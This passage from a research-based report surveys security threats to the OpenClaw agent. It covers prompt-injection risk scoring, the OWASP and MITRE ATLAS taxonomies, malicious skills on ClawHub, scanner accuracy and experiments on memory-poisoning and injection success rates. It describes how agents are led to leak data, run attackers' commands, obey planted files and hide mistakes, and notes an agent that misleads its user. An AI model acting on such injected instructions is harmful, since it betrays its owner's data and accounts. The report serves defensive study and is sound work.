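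Adding a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes suspicious web addresses from replies reduces all four to low. The injection is still highly likely to succeed, but the minimum of high and low is low, so the score falls to 1 × 3 = 3. Van hamme and colleagues conclude more generally that owners should focus on limiting what an injected instruction can do, since they can't reliably keep injections out.

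That conclusion is sound, but the 3 is optimistic for this developer. The attacker is a customer, and the agent's job is to answer customers by email, so a list of permitted recipients would have to include the attacker's address. The list would stop the agent from sending the data to an unknown address, but not from including it in a reply to the attacker. To prevent that, a person would have to check the agent's replies, or its access would have to be limited to the records of the customer it is answering.

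The sandbox result also depends on the database remaining reachable, which Van hamme and colleagues assume because the agent would otherwise be no use to the developer. Without a network, commands in a container would normally be unable to reach a database on another machine, which would stop both the theft and the agent's ordinary work.

### An overloaded database and an honest mistake

Two more trees concern the same database. In one, a competitor hides instructions on a web page that the developer later asks the agent to research. The agent runs a query so demanding that the booking service stops responding. With default settings, this also scores 9. Time limits on queries, a check on their estimated resource use and a cap on connections reduce the score to 3.

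The other tree has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that bookings must be unpaid, so it cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

Van hamme and colleagues replace the objective of manipulating the model with "unexpected model behaviour". Because the error doesn't depend on an attacker's skill, they estimate its likelihood directly and rate it moderate. The second objective, carrying out the harmful action, is highly likely because the agent can write to the database without anyone's approval. The lower of the two likelihoods is moderate, which gives a score of 2 × 3 = 6.

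| Harm | Source | Protections | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leaked | Malicious customer | Default | High | High | 9 |
| Customer records leaked | Malicious customer | Sandbox without network | High | High | 9 |
| Customer records leaked | Malicious customer | Recipient list and reply cleaning as well | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking service overloaded | Competitor | Default | High | High | 9 |
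| Booking service overloaded | Competitor | Limits on queries | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Default | Moderate | High | 6 |
| Booking records corrupted | Accident | Read-only database access | Low | High | 3 |

Read-only access prevents the accident, but it also prevents the agent from changing bookings, which is what the developer asked it to do. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest a control that fits the task better, in which the agent prepares the change and the database saves it only after a person confirms it. This works if the person notices that far too many bookings would be cancelled.

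The impact rating for this tree is also too high by their own assessment. They rate damage to the database's integrity as high when an attacker causes it and moderate when it is accidental, but they use the high rating for this accident because MATRA takes the worst case across all sources. With a moderate rating, the score would be 4 before the control and 2 after it. The control would still help, but the accident would look less urgent compared with the two attacks.

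None of the scores comes from attacking a real agent. Van hamme and colleagues set the likelihoods by expert judgment and suggest that test results or operating logs could improve them. The trees are most useful for showing which controls affect which route, and readers can check that reasoning without trusting the numbers. A MATRA rating applies to one owner, one attacker and one set of protections, so it is easier to dispute and correct than the single rating that OpenClaw's own threat model gives direct prompt injection for every owner.

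The accident is the clearest difference from ATLAS, whose tactics all require an adversary. An attacker wiping the database would fit Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, but ATLAS has no correct label for an agent that cancels the wrong bookings by itself. Real accidents of this kind happened later in 2026.

### OWASP's ten risks

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. They describe it as the work of hundreds of contributors, and its reviewers came from organisations including NIST, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute. The examples below come from their announcement.

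| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts redirect an agent, for instance to leak data | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent loads a poisoned component while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
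| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads to an attacker's code being run | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted text changes behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None |
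| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent is misaligned, conceals things or acts on its own | Replit |

A company can discuss ten agent security risks in an afternoon, but ATLAS has more than a hundred techniques and sub-techniques. The editors of a ranked list also have to decide which risks deserve attention first. ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique but doesn't rank techniques by importance.

OWASP's risks are broader than ATLAS's techniques, and some don't need an attacker. The developer's cancelled bookings would fit under Tool Misuse, and an agent that deliberately hid the mistake would fit under Rogue Agents. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers O'Reilly's worry that an agent can persuade its user to approve a dangerous action. ATLAS has a technique for an attacker who makes a model's answers look more trustworthy, but OWASP's description could also apply to an agent that misleads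 its user by mistake.

The breadth of OWASP's list makes it less useful for reconstructing an attack. In OWASP's terms, HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw involved goal hijacking, unexpected code execution and context poisoning. These labels don't show the order of events or that the agent was used for command and control, and a defender would need both to decide where to interrupt the attack.

The order of the ten risks is also the same for everyone. Insecure communication between agents may be the main worry for a company with fifty agents but irrelevant to someone with one agent and no sub-agents. In the announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues don't explain how they decided the order. They say the risks are not theoretical, but they give no example for four of them.

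Agreement between OWASP's list and ATLAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on both. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, reviewed OWASP's list, and Zenity had supplied the agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September. The appearance of memory poisoning in both is therefore not independent, though both would probably have included it anyway.

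### Checking six claims about gaps in ATLAS

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit that had published both of Huang's articles, argued in a draft note that ATLAS was missing six categories of threat to agents. It also stated that ATLAS had no tactics for lateral movement or command and control. People choosing between frameworks may rely on such claims, which they can check against MITRE's data file.

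Both statements about tactics were wrong when the note appeared. MITRE created Command and Control on 11 April 2024 and Lateral Movement on 27 October 2025. The error about Lateral Movement probably came from an old copy of the catalogue, since the note's totals of 15 tactics and 66 techniques match those MITRE gave for its September 2025 release. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, the November release already had 16 tactics and 84 techniques.

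The old copy explains only part of the problem, because the September release lacked Lateral Movement but already had Command and Control.

The table summarizes the subjects of the six categories. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents, and a delegation chain is a series of agents that pass on the authority to act for a user.

| Subject | Did the claim hold in March 2026? | Position in the July 2026 edition |
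|---|---|---|
| Lasting changes to an agent's memory or settings | No. MITRE had entries for both from September 2025 | Covered |
| An agent used as a command channel | No. MITRE created AI Agent (AML.T0108) on 30 January 2026 | Covered |
| Poisoned tools and MCP servers | Partly. An entry for a victim's use of a poisoned tool dated from 30 January | Covered by broader entries created on 30 March |
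| Credentials relayed along a delegation chain | Mostly. An entry for stolen access tokens dated from October 2025 | No specific entry |
| Movement from one agent to another | Mostly. The new tactic named agents as targets | No specific entry |
| A hijacked orchestrator | Yes | No specific entry |

The claim about memory and settings is the least excusable, because MITRE added those entries in the same September release that the note takes its totals from. The claim about command channels was true of that release but about two months out of date.

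The note correctly identified a gap in MITRE's coverage of poisoned tools. The January entry, under the technique User Execution, covers only the moment when a victim's agent uses a bad tool. Three days after the note, MITRE added entries for tools as a route into the supply chain and for tool poisoning in general, which later became important for installable skills. The note probably didn't prompt these additions, since they came so soon after it.

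The other three claims have held up better. An existing technique covers an attacker who steals an access token and uses it to log in to an AI service. It doesn't cover an attacker who manipulates an agent to which another agent has legitimately passed its authority, because no token is stolen. Since March 2025, ATLAS has had an entry for one kind of movement between agents, a worm whose prompt copies itself into a model's output and so spreads to other models. That entry doesn't cover a single instruction that a compromised agent sends to one other agent. None of the techniques numbered from AML.T0080 upwards, which include most of those written for agents, deals specifically with a hijacked orchestrator.

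Despite these gaps, an analyst could file the two sub-agent threats in Huang's third layer under AI Agent Tool Invocation, because OpenClaw's agents create sub-agents and message other sessions through tools. That label would show that an attacker misused a tool, but not that the victim now has a second agent to find and shut down.

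## February to November 2026: installable skills are studied as a supply chain

OpenClaw's developers rated malicious skills a critical threat without knowing how many there were. During 2026 several groups of researchers counted them, often by checking tens of thousands of skills. They treated skills as a software supply chain, the outside code and components that a program relies on.

Some of these researchers looked for malicious skills, which are written to cause harm, and others looked for careless skills, which are written in good faith but contain a weakness that someone else can exploit. The results are easy to confuse because both kinds of study report a percentage of "dangerous" skills.

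### What a skill contains and when it runs

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

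At first, the model's context contains only the skill's name and description. The model reads SKILL.md in full when a request seems to match, and reads the other files only when the instructions refer to them. The skill's author writes the description, and so strongly influences how often the model chooses the skill. The standard includes no check that the instructions stay within what the description covers.

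The model runs a script by issuing a command, usually because the instructions say to. It receives the script's output but not its source code, so it can act on a result without knowing what else the script did.

The script has the same permissions as the person running the agent unless the runtime confines it. A skill's author can list the tools it needs, but the standard does not require runtimes to enforce the list. Claude Code takes the list into account, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

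The owner approves a skill once, when installing it. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that this approval carries over to every later session and to later versions, because it is tied to the skill's name, not its contents. A skill can also edit files that the agent reads at startup, and those edits would remain after the owner removed the skill.

### Five weak points in an honest skill

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies only careless skills. It assumes an attacker who cannot change the skill or the registry and controls only something the agent reads, such as an email. In its example, a travel skill takes a city name from such an email and passes it to a script.

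Two of the weak points they describe are familiar from ordinary software packages:

- **Outdated libraries.** The skill may depend on a version of somebody else's code that has a publicly known flaw.
- **Unsafe code in the skill itself.** The travel script might treat the city name as part of a command.

The other three exist because an agent is running the skill:

- **Installation instructions.** SKILL.md may recommend a risky way to install something, such as downloading a script and running it unread. In an ordinary package this would be a note to a person. Here the model reads it whenever it uses the skill, and may do what it says.
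- **Passwords in the output.** If a script prints an access key, the key enters the model's context, where a later prompt injection could get at it.
- **The agent's own shell.** The shell is the program that interprets the agent's typed commands. It may treat part of the city name as a command and run it before the skill has even started, so the skill needs no flaw at all.

Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Software flagged possible weaknesses. One researcher checked all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors by hand, and a second checked samples.

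| Weak point | Skills flagged by software | Skills confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated library | 1,555 | 47 where text from the agent could reach the flaw |
| Unsafe code in the skill | 848 | 315 |
| Risky installation instructions in SKILL.md | 3,440 | About 910, estimated partly from samples |
| Passwords or keys in the output | 433 | 22 |

Known flaws in the libraries that skills use pose less risk than their frequency suggests. Among the skills whose library versions the researchers could determine, 49.6% used a version with a known flaw. But most skills declare no libraries, and in 97% of the affected skills, nothing the agent passes on reaches the faulty function. In a sandbox, the researchers could exploit none of the 14 library flaws they tried, compared with 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code.

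Skill authors rarely deal with known flaws in the libraries their skills use. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, authors had upgraded or removed the library for only 1.7% of the known flaws, although they had released new versions of more than half of these skills.

To test the shell's role, the researchers ran 200 of the skills flagged for unsafe code with a live agent and planted a harmless test command in the outside content. The command ran with 97 of the skills, and in 95 of these the agent had written it into its own command line in a form the shell would run. The researchers had already cleared the code of 56 of the 97. They then repeated the 97 cases twice, once with a shell and once with a tool that passes text to a program without one. The command ran in 92 cases with the shell and in 10 with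 the other tool.

The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and now very old model, so the success rate is a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between the two tools is more useful because it shows that most of this danger comes from the agent's runtime, so a registry could not remove it even by fixing every skill.

In total, 381 skills, or 0.8% of ClawHub, had an exploitable flaw in their own code, a reachable flaw in a library, or a confirmed leak of a password or key. This is a minimum because the code check covered only Python and JavaScript, and the total excludes risky installation instructions.

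Li, Wu and colleagues cite a much higher figure from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. They give the sample as 42,447 skills, but that was the number collected before filtering, which left 31,132. Those skills came from two other sites and were classified by software without a manual check. In the ClawHub study, manual checking showed that about three quarters of the matches for risky installation instructions were something else, often a security warning or a placeholder.

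### How many skills are malicious

One of the first counts came from Snyk, a company that sells security scanners. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, dated 5 February, report on 3,984 skills that had at some point been on ClawHub. They give three figures:

- 36.8% of the skills had a security issue.
- 13.4% had a critical one.
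- 76 skills, or 1.9%, were malicious.

Only the last figure comes from human review. The two percentages come from Snyk's own scanner, which the report recommends to readers. Many of the lesser issues don't involve malice. For example, the scanner counts a skill's reading of web pages or social media as a medium risk because these could contain a prompt injection.

Snyk reports that its critical-level checks caught 90 to 100% of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But the scanner had already flagged the malicious skills used in this test, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested a Snyk scanner that caught 28.7% of 3,944 malicious skills. Researchers had constructed most of those skills, so this is not the scanner's miss rate on a real registry, but it shows that Snyk's own test was too easy.

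The count of 76 is probably also far too low, because Snyk's staff did not have time to review everything the scanner flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by another security company, Koi, that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. The same month, Koi's audit uncovered a coordinated campaign called ClawHavoc. Li, Wu and colleagues put the campaign's eventual size at 1,184 skills or more.

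Three later studies covered many more skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) used public skill collections, *MalSkills* (2026) used seven registries, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used ClawHub as it stood on 20 April.

| Study | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flagged skills |
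| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Behaviour of the skills when run |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.3% | Manual review of 620 flagged skills |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | Test runs and manual review of 2,473 flagged skills |

The shares differ partly because a few people publish malicious skills in bulk. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills in the last row. The other 75 are about 0.1% of the registry. All these percentages count skills, not installations, so they are a poor guide to an owner's chance of picking a malicious one. Li, Wu and colleagues mention a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations, though such counts can be inflated, as O'Reilly showed with his own skill in January.

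Registries remove malicious skills, but often slowly. In February, Snyk named an account whose skills were still available, and in April *From Instructions to Exploits* found 20 malicious skills from the same account. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills could still be found through ClawHub's records.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the 157 skills from *Do Not Mention This to the User* and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They called a skill malicious only if they had evidence that its author meant to harm the user. By that standard, 34 were harmless, and the other 28 were either risky without ill intent or too unclear to judge.

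Most malicious skills seem to be a new way of delivering ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* examined 703 from ClawHub and found that 86.3% offered a harmless-looking task but first required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The same few campaigns account for many of these. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, including copies found in other collections, only 193 of the 703 remained.

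A small number of malicious skills had no equivalent in older package registries, because they tried to change the agent itself. One described the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and included a script that rewrote the agent's prompt. In *MalSkills*, 89.8% of the malicious skills stole data.

### Why scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills that ClawHub listed on 31 May. VirusTotal checks files against dozens of antivirus programs. A second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and permissions. Of all the listed skills, 52.8% were flagged by at least one scanner and 0.69% by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

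The 81.9% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, over three times as many skills as the other two scanners combined, so most of its flags could not have matched one of theirs. But VirusTotal and the pattern scanner flagged similar numbers of skills, yet agreed on only 6.5% of those that either flagged.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners are not at fault, because each looks for something different. Their best evidence is the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. However, those verdicts came from an automated review that used the scanners' results, so they don't independently show which scanner was right. SkillSpector had also flagged a much larger share of the skills that ClawHub judged clean (32.7%) than of those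 it judged malicious (6.8%). That is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' tests, where SkillSpector caught between 69% and 94% of malicious skills, depending on the language model it used. The two sets of malicious skills may be very different.

*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from four scanners on 386 skills, translating each scanner's categories into a common list of mechanisms, such as code execution or misuse of permissions. Even after this translation, only one scanner had reported the mechanism in 79.9% of cases. Some disagreements, though, are only about wording. In the paper's separate set of malicious skills, one scanner called an installation command a supply chain attack and another called the same command data exfiltration, and the two labels ended up under different mechanisms. A shared catalogue such as ATLAS could prevent this kind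 of confusion, provided that scanner makers applied its labels in the same way.

### What scanners miss

Disagreement between scanners doesn't show how often each is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Their abstract gives a total of 1,147, but the two groups add up to 1,477. The table shows each scanner's results with the language model that gave it the best overall score.

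| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, a community project | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own engine, rules only | 92.6% | 0% |

ClawHub's engine never blocked a benign skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. ClawHub runs it alongside other scanners, so the registry as a whole may catch more. *MalSkills* offers some evidence about whole registries, as it found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three registries, including ClawHub, that run or claim to run security checks.

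Even the best scanner in the table would block many harmless skills if a registry let it block skills automatically. If it checked the 66,157 skills from April, 627 of them malicious, at the error rates in the table, it would catch about 583 of the malicious skills and miss 44. It would also block more than 4,000 harmless ones, so about seven out of every eight blocked skills would be harmless. The real proportion might be lower, because some of the benign skills in the test had looked malicious to earlier researchers.

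Many of the errors come from misjudging things the scanner noticed. In about three quarters of the misses by scanners with a language model, the scanner found something suspicious but rated it too low or dismissed it. The most common false alarms, 36% of those examined, concerned access to passwords or local data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that issued it.

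These errors look fixable. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its average score improved in eight of nine settings. Vetting can also be cheap. With the model that gave the best result, skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, or less than $100 for all of ClawHub. With GPT-5.4, it cost about 50 cents per skill and blocked nearly five times as many benign skills.

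Even a better scanner would check a skill only as it was on the day of the scan. Snyk's report describes the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill regularly downloaded new instructions from Moltbook's website. The report does not suggest that Moltbook meant any harm, but whoever controlled the website could have changed what every agent using the skill did, and the version a scanner had approved would have contained nothing malicious.

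### Skills that do harm together

In October 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues reported in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* that combinations of malicious skills led agents to take an unwanted action in 74.2% of attempts across six models. For one model, the rate was 84.3% when the work was split across separate skills and 17.4% when a single skill did all of it.

Reviewing skills one at a time cannot rule this out, because the harm depends on what one skill does with the results of another. A registry also couldn't realistically test every combination, since ClawHub's 67,453 skills make about 2.3 billion pairs, before counting larger groups or skills from elsewhere. The agent's runtime is in a better position because it has access to the list of installed skills and the owner's request, and it can require approval for a risky action regardless of which skill led to it.

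### New ATLAS entries

MITRE added entries for this supply chain in two batches, on 30 March and 31 July 2026.

| Entry | Identifier | Created | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | AML.T0109 | 30 March | Realized |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | AML.T0110 | 30 March | Realized |
| Tool poisoning: Definition and Instructions | AML.T0110.000 | 31 July | Demonstrated |
| Tool poisoning: Implementation | AML.T0110.001 | 31 July | Realized |
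| Tool poisoning: Runtime Response | AML.T0110.002 | 31 July | Feasible |
| AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | AML.T0111 | 30 March | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | AML.T0115 | 31 July | Realized |

In a rug pull, an attacker publishes something harmless, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a malicious update. This exploits the lasting approval that Li, Wu and colleagues describe. OpenClaw's developers call a similar threat skill update poisoning, but in their version the attacker takes over somebody else's popular skill. Under MITRE's definition of a rug pull, the same attacker publishes both versions, so an attack through a stolen account fits better under the older and broader entry for supply chain compromise.

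Reputation inflation means making a malicious component look trustworthy. MITRE's description emphasises real signals, such as a developer account with a history of legitimate projects, so O'Reilly's faked downloads fit the entry's name better than its description.

The technique Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts covers attackers putting a malicious dataset, model or tool where others will find it. Its sub-technique for agent tools mentions skill registries and gives OpenClaw's as an example. An analyst can now record the publication of a malicious skill separately from its installation by a victim. This distinction is useful because a registry can act against publication and an owner can act against installation.

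Tool poisoning covers what is wrong with the tool itself, and MITRE explicitly includes skills. Since July it has had three sub-techniques, according to where the attacker puts the malicious part:

- **Definition and Instructions** covers text that the model reads in order to use the tool, including a skill's instruction file. The model may be affected without ever calling the tool, because its description is already in the context. MITRE also includes descriptions that change how the agent uses a different, trustworthy tool.
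- **Implementation** covers the tool's code. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the message as requested but secretly copies in the attacker. The model doesn't have to fall for anything, so training it to resist prompt injection would not help.
- **Runtime Response** covers what the tool sends back. A malicious tool can mix instructions for the model with genuine results.

MITRE grades malicious instructions as demonstrated rather than realized, which looks too low. Snyk reported in February that 91% of its confirmed malicious skills contained hidden or deceptive instructions, and real attackers had published those skills. MITRE may regard them as ordinary malware.

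### Poisoned tool, poisoned data or ordinary malware

MITRE revised the main tool poisoning entry in July to separate it from two similar threats. The owner in the Telegram example might install a skill that looks up conference dates. If the skill's author wrote it to add malicious instructions to its results, it is a poisoned tool. If the skill returns a database record in which somebody else has planted the same instructions, only the data is poisoned. If the lookup works as described but the package delivers a password stealer, MITRE suggests that "malicious package" may be a better label than tool poisoning.

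The owner would have to respond differently in each case. Uninstalling the skill deals with a poisoned tool, but it would not clean up a poisoned database, which could affect other skills that read from it. Uninstalling is also not enough after ordinary malware, because the password stealer may still be on the computer.

The boundary between tool poisoning and ordinary malware is the hardest to apply, and the most common kind of malicious skill can fall on both sides. A skill with a fake prerequisite delivers conventional malware, which fits the label "malicious package". But it often does so through an instruction in SKILL.md for the agent to install something, and MITRE counts malicious text in a skill's instruction file as tool poisoning. Two careful analysts could therefore label most of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench* differently. Using both labels would be reasonable, since "tool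 poisoning" describes how the malware arrived and "malicious package" describes what it was.

None of these entries covers a carelessly written skill, because each requires an attacker to have tampered with something or published it. If a stranger's email exploits a flaw in a travel skill written in good faith, an analyst can label the email as indirect prompt injection and the resulting command as tool invocation. The flaw has no label in that mapping, although it is the part the skill's author could fix.

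## March to November 2026: experiments test how often the attacks succeed

OpenClaw's developers estimated likelihoods by judgement, and a maturity grade in ATLAS means only that a technique has worked at least once. During 2026, several groups of researchers attacked running OpenClaw agents and counted how often the attacks succeeded. The success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the attacks reached the model by different routes and partly because the researchers defined success differently.

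### Group chats, email and web pages

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran OpenClaw on a server and gave it live test accounts for WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, a browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. The attacker could only put text or code where the agent would come across it. The 169 attacks had five goals, including sending out private files, switching off the firewall and transferring money. An attack succeeded if the planted content affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each case, and the researchers also checked for real effects, such as a sent email or a changed security setting.

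| Route | Attacks per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetched web page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
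| All routes | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

In the group chats, an unverified member gave the agent instructions directly. The attack worked even from an account that had never paired with the agent and could not message it privately. Zhao and colleagues found that the runtime passes group messages to the model under the role "user", while fetched pages and emails arrive as tool results. The model therefore receives a stranger's message with the same label as the owner's, so a better model would not necessarily solve the problem.

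The totals depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Of the 169 attacks, 18 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 of those came through group chats. If the owner keeps the agent out of group chats, the figure is 3 of 154, or about 2%. Even a result of 0% in 50 attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

Success rates also depend on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, reports an average success rate of 19.6% using a language model as the judge and 15.4% using a rule-based check on the same attacks.

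### Instructions that stay in the agent's files

Three other experiments studied attacks that last beyond one conversation. They separated these attacks into two stages, first getting malicious text into the files that an agent loads in later sessions, and then getting the agent to act on that text.

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to the files on a Mac and to live accounts with Gmail and the payment processor Stripe. They ran 88 cases five times on each of four models. The planted text arrived as prompts to the agent or inside a skill. An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action without first asking for confirmation. The researchers verified the actions independently of the agent, for instance by checking with Stripe that a refund had gone through. With clean files, the agents took the harmful action in 24.6% of attempts on average.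 The rate rose to 74.4% with a poisoned memory, 68.3% with a poisoned skill, and 64.3% with poisoned identity files, which describe the agent's persona, its owner and its working rules. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10.0% to an average of 44.2%.

In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less access. They object that some earlier tests let the attacker write to the agent as its user, and an agent has little reason to refuse its user's request to edit a file. Their attacker could plant text only through outside content such as emails, web pages and files. They ran 150 tests of whether the attacker could plant text, and another 150 of whether files that were already poisoned led to harm later. They judged success by the state of the files and applications afterwards.

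*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 288 cases three times on OpenClaw and on Claude Code, testing each agent with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two thirds of the cases, the attacker controlled one outside document or message. In the rest, the attack came from a collaborator with few privileges. The researchers then removed the attacker's text, opened a new session and set an ordinary task. The attack succeeded if the finished work used the attacker's choice, such as the wrong payee in an expense summary. No money moved, so the experiment measures bad decisions rather than losses.

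These are the results for OpenClaw, with the range across models:

| Experiment | Models | Text planted | Agent acted on planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Tu and colleagues, memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 87.5–100% | 60.0–89.2% |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues, identity files | The same four | 65.4–96.2% | 60.8–93.1% |
| Li, Hu and colleagues, all lasting files and skills | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7–81.3% | 44.7–90.7% |
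| Wang, Feng and colleagues, outside content only | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0–83.3% | 75.0–76.4% |

The planting rates are much higher than the rates for email and web pages in *LivePI*, but each planting experiment favoured the attacker in some way. Wang, Tu and colleagues put many of their planting requests to the agent directly. Li, Hu and colleagues kept only tests that had already succeeded at least once against OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 20.1% of the planting tests their system generated passed that filter, though some of the others failed because the test itself was faulty. In *MemHarmBench*, the user's first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which helps the attacker more than asking only for a summary would. The researchers also allowed one follow-up if the agent hadn't stored the rule.

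The second column of results is more robust because it doesn't depend on how the malicious text got into the files. In all three experiments, once the text was there, most models acted on it more than half the time.

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the success rate of the whole attack. In *MemHarmBench*, OpenClaw with GPT-5 stored the rule in 480 of 576 attempts made through outside content and later followed it in 360, so the whole attack succeeded 62.5% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 57.3% of the time.

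The owner might not notice the attack. In 55.7% of the cases where the agent had stored the rule, it followed the rule, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour, averaged over both agents and both models. The effect faded slowly in a separate test of Claude Code with GPT-5, where the agent followed 70% of the stored rules straight away and 60% after four unrelated sessions.

None of these experiments used the strongest models available by December 2026. The newest model tested was Claude Haiku 5.5. Wang, Feng and colleagues ran it in Claude Code and hid instructions in an image on a web page. In a later session, the model favoured the attacker's product in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean.

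### What the defences changed

Zhao and colleagues added a filter on what the model reads and a set of rules that allow each tool call, block it or refer it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way, the attacks' success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. On ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for this set-up and its attacks, and they counted a referral to a person as a success for the defence, even though a tired owner might approve the request and let the attack through.

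Marking outside text as untrusted, as OpenClaw's runtime does for web pages, seems much less effective. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested a defence of this kind, called Spotlight, on models outside OpenClaw. The attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and hardly changed for Kimi K2.5.

Wang, Tu and colleagues got the best results against poisoned files with a security skill that makes the agent go through a checklist before it acts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the skill reduced the attack success rate from 89.2% to 17.5% when the agent's memory was poisoned. The rate fell only from 88.5% to 63.8% with poisoned skills, because a skill's code can do harm without the model considering each step.

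They also told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. This reduced the average planting rate from 87.0% to 5.0%, but no model then made more than 13.2% of legitimate updates, all of which had gone through before. The owner could presumably still approve those updates, so the agent may still be able to learn, but with frequent interruptions for its owner.

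The runtime can affect an attack's success rate as much as the model does. Li, Hu and colleagues ran the same four models in SeClaw, an agent built with more emphasis on security than OpenClaw. Planting succeeded in 13.0% of tests on average in SeClaw and 65.7% in OpenClaw. SeClaw also completed fewer of the ordinary tasks in those tests, 52.8% compared with 78.5%.

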